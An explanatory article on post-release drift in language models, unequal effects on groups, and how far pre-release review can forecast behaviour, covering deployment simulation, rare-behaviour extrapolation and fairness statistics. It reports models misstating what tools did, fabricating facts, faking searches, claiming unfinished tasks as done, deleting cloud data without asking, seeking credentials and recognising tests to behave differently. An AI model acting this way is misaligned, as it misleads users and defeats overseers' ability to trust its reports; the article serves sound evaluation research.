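# How language models change after release, whom they affect unequally, and how much review before release can foresee

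## What is reviewed before release, and what can change or differ afterwards

A general-purpose language model is trained to continue or answer text on almost any subject. Different people can use the same model for very different tasks, such as summarising a medical record or ranking job applicants. Review before release, or pre-deployment review, covers all the tests and judgements a company makes about a model, or an update to one, before users get it. After release, the company keeps updating the model, other companies build it into their products, and people bring it problems that the testers did not choose. The effects can also be unequal, with one group getting worse decisions or answers than another. Researchers disagree about how much of this a review can foresee.

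### From a trained model to a decision about a person

A language model goes through several steps before it affects anyone, and different parties control them. The first is training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post by the company behind ChatGPT, describes the later stages of training. Engineers start with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, and train it on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. They then have it answer prompts, score the answers using reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

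Users rarely use the finished model alone. The provider adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), filters, and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. These additions can even change which model answers. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, came with classifiers that detected cybersecurity requests and passed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened automatically in Anthropic's own apps. The API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, refused flagged requests unless the caller had arranged a fallback. Anyone testing Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding app had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

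*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes providers, who make a model available to others, from deployers, who build it into a product or an internal process. The payments company Klarna is a deployer when it runs a customer assistant on OpenAI's models. A website that hosts other people's models counts as a provider even if it did not train them. One company can be both a provider and a deployer, and under the European Union's AI Act a deployer that modifies a model heavily enough may also take on a provider's duties.

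Finally, a person or an automatic rule acts on the output, as when a recruiter reads a score and invites one applicant. Raman and colleagues note that the people who act on outputs differ in how sceptical they are of a system and how free they are to overrule it, so the same output can lead to different decisions in two offices. The deployer usually controls this step, and the provider may know little about it. Citing earlier research, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its own customers, and passes the information back.

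### What a review contains

OpenAI's post lists what the company did before releasing a model in 2025. It ran the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method, for mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model and judged whether its answers felt right. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and the company also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The most advanced models also underwent tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

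OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block releases. In the same post, it said it would in future treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

Reviews in 2026 cover more topics. A document Anthropic published that June has separate sections on harmful requests in single messages and in longer conversations, child safety, self-harm, disordered eating, political even-handedness, election integrity and the misuse of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). One section reports results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Many of the questions leave out facts needed for an answer, so a model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype. For a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that an outside evaluation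 group, METR, had also tested how far the model could speed up AI research.

Each of these methods has limits. A benchmark is repeatable, which makes it good for comparing versions, but it covers only the questions somebody wrote. Red teaming shows that a failure is possible but gives little idea of how often ordinary users will run into it. An A/B test involves ordinary users, but few of them, so a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would probably not turn up in a trial of 10,000. Averages can also hide a decline within a small group. If a group makes up 2% of users and its satisfaction falls from 80% to 60%, the overall figure drops by 0.4 percentage points, which few companies would notice.

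Most tests also examine only the model's output. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. Those figures are now three years old, and the newer reviews include long conversations and agents carrying out tasks, but the provider still runs them without a deployer's workflow or the people who will act on the results.

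### Why a released system may behave differently later

Drift is a change over time in a released system's behaviour or in the effects of that behaviour, whatever the cause. The most obvious cause is an update to the model. Providers often offer snapshots, which are fixed versions, and aliases, which are names that the provider can point at successive versions. A deployer that calls an alias may suddenly get a new model. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025, which made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, reached users this way, under an unchanged name. Zhou (2026) observes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a new model version can alter a product's behaviour without a visible change to the product's own code.

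A provider can also change the system around a model without changing the model itself, for instance by rewriting the system prompt or tightening a filter. A deployer that keeps using the same snapshot of the model may still notice the difference. Deployers also make their own changes, and the provider has not reviewed the model in combination with any of them. Deployers edit their instructions to the model, replace the documents it draws its answers from, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

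The way people use a system can change even when nobody modifies the system. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. A test suite from the year before would have given such conversations too little weight, however well the model scored on it. In machine learning, a change in the inputs is called data drift. Zhou distinguishes it from concept drift, in which the inputs stay the same but the right answer to them changes. For example, if a hospital revises its rules, an assistant that keeps giving last year's correct answer will be wrong.

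These causes need different checks. Rerunning the original tests can detect an update to the model if the tests cover the affected behaviour. It cannot detect a change in use, because the test questions are the same, and if the world has changed, the old answer key is out of date. Rerunning tests can also raise false alarms. Language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a changed answer is weak evidence of a changed model. A null test compares two samples from the same unchanged model to show how much difference chance alone produces. Rao and colleagues include unforeseen outputs and drift among their reasons for measuring systems after release.

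### What differential impact means

Differential impact is a difference between groups in the decisions, quality of service or harm they receive from a system. Such a difference is not necessarily unfair. Zhou counts a systematic difference as bias only if no clinically or operationally relevant factor justifies it, and deciding which factors are relevant requires knowledge of the setting.

US employment law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both and, as National Law Review noted in April 2026, applies to AI hiring tools as it does to any other selection procedure. Disparate treatment means treating like cases differently because of a person's group. For example, a model might give a résumé a lower score when the name at the top is a woman's. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face has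 unequal results. The classic example is a minimum height for a job, which excludes more women than men even though it applies equally to everyone. A language model could produce the same effect by marking down every applicant who has a gap in employment, if one group has more such gaps than another.

For unequal results in hiring, US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule. Suppose that an employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.45, and their ratio is

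0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

Under the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this employer would have to show that the procedure is valid for the job. If it had selected 48 from the second group, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

The rule is rough, and the guidelines allow for that. If the employer had seen only 20 applicants from each group and selected 12 and 9, the ratio would again be 0.75, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three. With 100 applicants in each group, at the same selection rates, it would arise about one time in thirty. Selecting 600 of 1,000 and 500 of 1,000 gives a ratio of 0.83, which passes, although chance would almost never produce such a gap. The guidelines let agencies treat smaller differences as adverse impact if they are both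 statistically and practically significant. Agencies also look first at the whole selection process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually leave its parts alone. A model that screens résumés is one such part, and a later interview may shrink or widen the gap it leaves.

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded on June 9 that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not end liability for disparate impact, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). The ratio also remains a convenient measure whatever its legal force.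 The change is a small example of concept drift, because a model trained on the law as it stood in 2025 would still describe the rule to an employer as settled.

Many differences between groups don't involve selection. Raman and colleagues give the example of speech recognition, which makes more errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Zhou imagines an assistant for clinical research that offers fuller guidance to large academic centres than to small community sites. In both cases everyone gets a result, but some results are worse, so there are no selection rates to compare and the four-fifths rule does not apply. Differences in quality can still lead to differences in later decisions. If a court relies on automatic transcripts, the errors enter the official record and may affect the judgment.

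### The paired test and its limits

Much of the evidence on bias in language models comes from paired tests, which researchers had long used to study human employers and landlords. The experimenter makes two copies of a résumé that differ only in one cue, such as the name, and asks the model to score each. The experimenter repeats this with many résumés and names, scoring each copy several times because the model's answers vary randomly, and can then attribute the average difference in scores to the cue.

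This is strong evidence about how the model treats like cases, but it doesn't show whether a neutral rule produces unequal results. The model that marks down employment gaps would give both copies the same score and pass, yet an employer using it might select one group at 0.75 times the rate of the other. Names are also imperfect cues, since they can suggest age or social class as well as sex or race. The result applies only to the model, instructions and kind of document tested.

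A paired test also cannot show whether anyone acted on the output. Suppose a test finds that a model scores one group half a point lower on a scale of 100, and two employers use that model. If the first interviews everyone above 50 and most of its applicants score near 80, the difference changes almost nothing. If the second interviews only the top ten of a thousand applicants with closely bunched scores, half a point may decide who gets an interview.

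### Three views of what review can do

There are three views on what review before release can achieve. The first is that it can become a forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes replaying real past conversations up to a user's message, having the unreleased model write the next reply, and comparing the predicted rate of misbehaviour with the rate users later encounter. The second view is that no review can foresee the effects of a general model, either because this is impossible in principle (the strong form) or only because current methods miss too much (the weak form). Weidinger and colleagues, who also want testing before release, come closer to the weak form when they compare such models to medicines, whose unexpected side effects and off-label uses are "nearly impossible to anticipate" before the medicines reach patients. Raman and colleagues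 represent the third view, that each application needs testing where people use it, because what counts as fair depends on the setting and deployers are closest to it. The disagreement depends on questions that evidence can inform: how much released models change and why, whether a finding of bias in one test holds for another setting or the next version, and whether monitoring after release can detect what the review missed.

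## The view that review before release can be made to predict behaviour in use

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and the longer paper behind that post, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attribute what reviews have missed to the choice of test questions. Most tests before release use prompts written by hand, generated with a model, or picked from real conversations because they had caused trouble. These prompts leave out most of what people ask. They also give little idea of how often a failure will happen, because hard cases are far more common among them than in ordinary use. A model may also recognise the test and behave differently.

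If that explanation is right, the remedy is better sampling. People will probably ask the next model much the same things they asked the last one, so a company can replay old conversations with the new model and count the failures. Nobody has to imagine each failure beforehand, because coverage depends on how many conversations the company can replay and how well it can spot faults in the replies. The company gets an estimated rate, such as 20 violations per 100,000 replies, which it can later compare with the real rate. OpenAI's researchers still want red teaming and deliberately hard prompts for severe failures that are too rare to turn up in a sample.

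### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and the company wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave. It draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. For each message, it keeps only the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the live one.

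An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add what it finds to their list. For each category on the list, they write a grader, an instruction that describes the fault and is given to another model to judge whether a reply contains it. They then make no further changes to the graders. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that category. If the company releases the model, it runs the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and checks whether the list missed an important fault, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were to the actual rates.

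In the paper's notation, r(5.4 → 5.2) is the rate at which GPT-5.4 misbehaves when it continues conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. The paper uses it to estimate r(5.4), the rate in GPT-5.4's own deployment. The two rates can differ even if users ask for the same things, because the simulation stops after one reply and GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

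The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories, eleven of disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it.

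The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and filed new predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes. The main GPT-5.4 results come from this second set.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts if a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI's older method uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to give bad answers, and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. When the rate of a fault in those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the older method 54%. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for about 84% of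 changes that large.

The gap between 92% and 54% is based on only thirteen cases. The simulation got twelve right and the older method got seven. Three of the older method's six misses were in the extremism category, where no model had failed on any of the difficult prompts, so the method predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 cases right and the older method got 16.

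The researchers also compared the forecast rates with the real ones across 60 pairs of category and deployment, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are common in every model and others are always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, and using the previous model's rates unchanged as the forecast gives about 0.87.

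A harder test is whether the simulation beats the assumption that nothing will change, and overall it did not. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was closer to the actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It beat the older method in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers don't count that result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

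The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its prediction was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Companies most need to know about the large changes, but looking only at those 11 categories favours the simulation, because they are the ones where assuming no change turned out to be wrong, and nobody knows which those are before a release.

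Four categories show the range of results. The figures are incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 misstated what its tools had done three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The conventional tests in the study produced no forecast for that category. The simulation's worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser tool to do a sum while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 and the real rate was 35.2, an underestimate by a factor of 21. The rate was tripling, but a company that trusted the forecast would have thought the problem nearly solved.

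Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that their audit for new faults would have found it before that model's release. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common fault, and they ran the audit after the release. They found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in real traffic for GPT-5.4. With 700,000 conversations, they could rule out any that was more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming the audit never misses a fault that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

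### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live one, or because people use the new model differently. OpenAI's researchers separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 continue prefixes from its own deployment as well as from GPT-5.2's. Any difference between the results on its own prefixes and GPT-5.4's real rates must come from the environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. The difference between the results on the two sets of prefixes shows the effect of the change in use.

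The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This supports the view that review can become a forecast, because a company can repair its own test software but has little control over what its users do. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that served real ones, which they have since fixed. But their result may not extend to larger changes. The four models followed one another within months and had similar features, and the researchers warn against treating the results as evidence about sudden jumps in capability.

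Testing an agent realistically takes more than a matching set of software. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and a company can't test an unreleased model on live systems. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools. It gives this model a copy of the code from the time, a record of past tool responses, and the original conversation. The researchers showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. When the simulating model had none of this material, the figure was 11.6%.

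Rates also changed while a single model was in use. For the typical category, they varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusted system prompts and other settings during these deployments, so the variation doesn't come only from users. The researchers checked the GPT-5.4 forecasts against a window from 7 to 21 days after release. Because rates can shift during a deployment, a forecast that is right for those two weeks may be wrong two months later. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which would help forecast the start of a deployment but not later changes.

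### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass review and then misbehave in use. To measure evaluation awareness, OpenAI's researchers gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and about 5.1% of simulated ones. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

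A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about it while working, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. In 1.2–26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. On every measure, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

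Newer models may be better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so the gap between it and Astra's result may reflect Astra's own tendencies as well as flaws in the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received fewer severe flags than Sol, but this filter cannot exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra in its own scenarios, found explicit awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were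 not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI has since made such forecasts a regular part of its system cards. It estimated rates of disallowed content from real traffic for GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives forecasts for GPT-5.6, including about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 turns and a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

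The same card reports that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much to compare the old estimates with the new measurements. A company can check such forecasts fairly only if it keeps its measuring procedure fixed from one release to the next, but a company that is improving its tools has good reasons to change it.

OpenAI checked its forecast for internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol by monitoring its employees' coding work. The simulation had predicted that Sol would take severe misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5, and the monitoring showed an increase of similar size. Some of the replayed tasks came from an unfinished version of Sol already in use inside the company, which made the prediction easier than one for an entirely new model. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal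 coding tasks. Its monitor raised 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, although Astra had more flags for searching for credentials. OpenAI treats these figures mainly as evidence about internal use, since its employees' work differs from its customers'.

### Forecasts without private data

These forecasts all come from the company that owns the conversations. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried the same procedure on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. They used 100,000 of these conversations for each of three models, and their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

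In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat estimates and the real rates. The estimates' errors were about 37 times larger for agent-related faults, such as lying about tools, than for other categories. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, so the data contain little of the long, tool-based work in which such faults arise.

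Public data allows comparisons between companies, which have no access to each other's logs. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four laboratories answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked an OpenAI model to judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment tests, the two rankings were nearly identical. They aren't sure how to interpret this, because Petri tests for dangerous behaviour in invented scenarios, while WildChat consists largely of short, ordinary conversations. Both rankings may reflect a general difference in quality between models. The judge may also have favoured models from its own company, although a second OpenAI judge gave almost the same order.

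### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

OpenAI says its method can detect only faults that occur in at least about one message in 200,000. A rarer fault may never appear in the sample, yet a service that handles billions of messages could still produce it many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, proposes a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller test.

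Their method relies on the randomness of a model's answers. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 will look safe to anyone who tries it once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for each query in a small test set and look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. Their assumption, which they take from the statistics of extreme values, amounts to

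−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose that a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest 1% each have at least one chance in 10^8 of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one chance in 10^4. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, when the queries are ten times rarer. If this pattern holds, the exponent will be 2 for the riskiest one in 10,000 and 1 for the riskiest one in 100,000. A deployment with 100,000 similar queries should include about one that produces the behaviour a tenth of the time. A tester who tried each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

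A chance of one in 10^8 is too small to measure by asking a question repeatedly. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose a particular harmful sentence and used the model's word probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to write it. Wu and Hilton had earlier studied the same problem in small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They got their best estimates by searching for inputs that lead to the rare output and then correcting for the search.

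Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler one that fitted a bell curve to all the queries did so in 72%. A forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten can still distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. A smaller experiment, closer to real use, sampled complete answers and checked them for any useful instructions. Three times out of four, the method correctly predicted whether at least one query would produce such instructions more than half the time.

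The forecast assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails. It can fail because attackers change their prompts when a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. The largest deployments in the study's experiments were also far smaller than a real service. Extrapolation can use a sample to predict behaviour over a larger volume of similar traffic, but, like deployment simulation, it cannot account for changes in the traffic.

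### What the forecasts leave out

OpenAI's study covered only ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding product Codex and any conversation with a file attached. It therefore left out employers screening applicants through the API and people uploading a CV for advice. The 20 rates describe consumer chat, so a deployer with its own system prompt and documents cannot assume that they apply to its product.

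A company has no past conversations to replay for a new kind of product. Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Earlier conversations can show how Astra continues a coding task that an employee began, but they contain little about what people will hand over to an always-on agent. Serious failures can also happen outside the traffic that a company chooses to replay. The break-in at the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 resulted from OpenAI agents' attempts at difficult problems in a cybersecurity test, a situation that a replay of consumer chats or employees' coding requests would not have included.

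The list of 20 categories also contains no measure of differences between groups. The closest category is hate, which covers abusive, demeaning or violent content about protected classes. A model that gave one group fuller medical advice than another could pass every grader, because a grader reads one conversation at a time and each reply might be acceptable by itself. The study's results are therefore not evidence about whether a model affects groups unequally.

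The method could include such a measure. An evaluator could run paired tests on ordinary conversations by changing a name or another cue in real prefixes. However, OpenAI removes identifying information before it replays anything, which protects users but also removes some of the cues the test needs.

For now, OpenAI tests bias separately. In its test of GPT-5.6, a user gives a name more common among men or among women, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as asking for a fairy tale. Another model rates whether the replies differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. OpenAI chose the roughly 600 prompts because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown a lot of bias on them. It considers them about ten times as hard as normal traffic, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the bias users will meet. Dividing by a fixed number is a much rougher way to predict ordinary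 use than replaying real conversations, and the test compares only men's and women's names.

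## The view that no review before release can foresee a general model's effects

Forecasts from old conversations depend on people using the next model much as they used the last. Some researchers and policy groups doubt that this holds for long, and want governments and companies to rely more on evidence from use. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, write that information from before release "can not fully predict" a system's effects, because the risk depends on how people use it and which tools they connect to it. Stein and Dunlop (2024) make a stronger claim in *Safe beyond sale*, that many harms "cannot be reliably anticipated" before a model becomes available. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the London research body that published their post, also interviewed 16 experts for a longer study, *Under the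 radar?* (2024), and one of them called listing everything that might go wrong "an intractable problem".

These statements do not go as far as the strong form of the view, which holds that foresight is impossible in principle. The words "fully" and "reliably" leave room for partial forecasts, and the institute's researchers are confident that effort and money can overcome many of the obstacles. Weidinger and colleagues want more testing before release because an early fix is cheaper and can be more thorough. Support for the strong form must therefore come from the arguments behind the statements. An argument supports it only if the gap in foresight would remain even for a reviewer with unlimited time and money and access to everything anyone knew at release. If more tests or better access would close the gap, the argument supports only the weak form.

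### Open-ended use

People use many products in ways the makers did not intend, but companies design generative AI to be open-ended, so the developer of a general model cannot list all its uses, and testers have no precise thing to measure. Several of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said they could not design a safety test without knowing what a model was for.

The harm from an error also depends on the setting. If an AI assistant gets a court deadline wrong, a law firm clerk who checks every date can fix the mistake in a minute, but a person without a lawyer may lose the case.

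Reviewers can forecast a model's rate of failure without listing all its uses, even though no finite set of tests can cover an unlimited list. An insurer can similarly estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. Deployment simulation, the main reply to this view, also covers requests that no tester thought of, as long as people have already made similar ones. Much of the information about settings exists before release too. The law firm knows who checks its dates, and the provider could ask. The only uses that no reviewer can assess are those nobody has invented yet, and how much harm those cause is an empirical question.

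New uses of a model often cause harms that are already known. One of Stein and colleagues' first examples is a recruiter's AI system that discriminates against applicants because of their names. Researchers had documented the same bias in human employers twenty years earlier, so a reviewer in 2024 had good reason to test for it. Failures also recur from model to model. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a test of 34 models, each of the 15 worst questions caused a high-risk error in more than half of the models, and the worst caused one in 97%. A reviewer who knew where the first few models had failed could have guessed much of what would go wrong with the rest, but only on questions that somebody had already asked.

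One of the institute's interviewees suggested copying aviation, where regulators certify aircraft by type rather than defining safety once for everything that flies. Reviewers would approve a model for a named application and examine only the faults that matter there. This would make the task manageable, but reviewers would not try to approve a general model for general use.

### Rare failures

A failure may be too rare to appear in any test of practical size. Suppose that a reviewer runs n test conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit on p is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

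(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which drug safety specialists use when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm.

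After 10,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of conversations, so a service that handles 100 million conversations could produce anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication but treats it as a first approximation, because real failures may come in clusters. A reviewer would need 300 million clean tests to lower the limit to one failure in 100 million conversations.

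The limit is much looser for a small group of users. A group that accounts for 2% of the 10,000 tests has only 200 of them, and a clean result for those 200 allows a failure rate of up to 1.5%. For any group, a clean result sets a limit on failures in use only if the tests are a random sample of the conversations that will follow.

Plain sampling is the least efficient way to look for rare events. Researchers have at least two other methods besides the extrapolation from small tests that Jones and colleagues proposed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampling answers from that version, and correcting for the alteration. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a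 case. This method needs far fewer samples than sampling the original model until it fails.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch is a next word with a known probability. A program searches the branches most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The model's chance of giving a harmful answer is guaranteed to be at least this total. The guarantee covers only one fixed prompt, and both methods need a definition of harm before the search starts.

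Rare failures therefore take a lot of effort to find, and better methods reduce that effort. Rarity would support the strong form of the view only if there were also another problem, such as nobody knowing how to recognise the failure.

### Small groups

Comparing two groups takes far more data than checking whether a model works on average. Suppose that a medical model makes errors in 29% of cases in one group and 31% in another, and that a reviewer examines n cases from each. The difference between the two observed rates will vary by chance, with a standard error of

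√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For the reviewer to have an 80% chance of seeing one that large, the true difference d has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Setting d equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d².

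For rates of 0.29 and 0.31, the expression in square brackets is 0.4198 and d is 0.02, so n is about 8,200 cases per group. A one-point difference would need four times as many, because d is squared. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of the formula for groups of unequal size. The sample must also be larger when only some people can suffer the error. To measure how often the model misses a disease that 10% of patients have, the reviewer needs ten times as many patients to get the same number of relevant cases.

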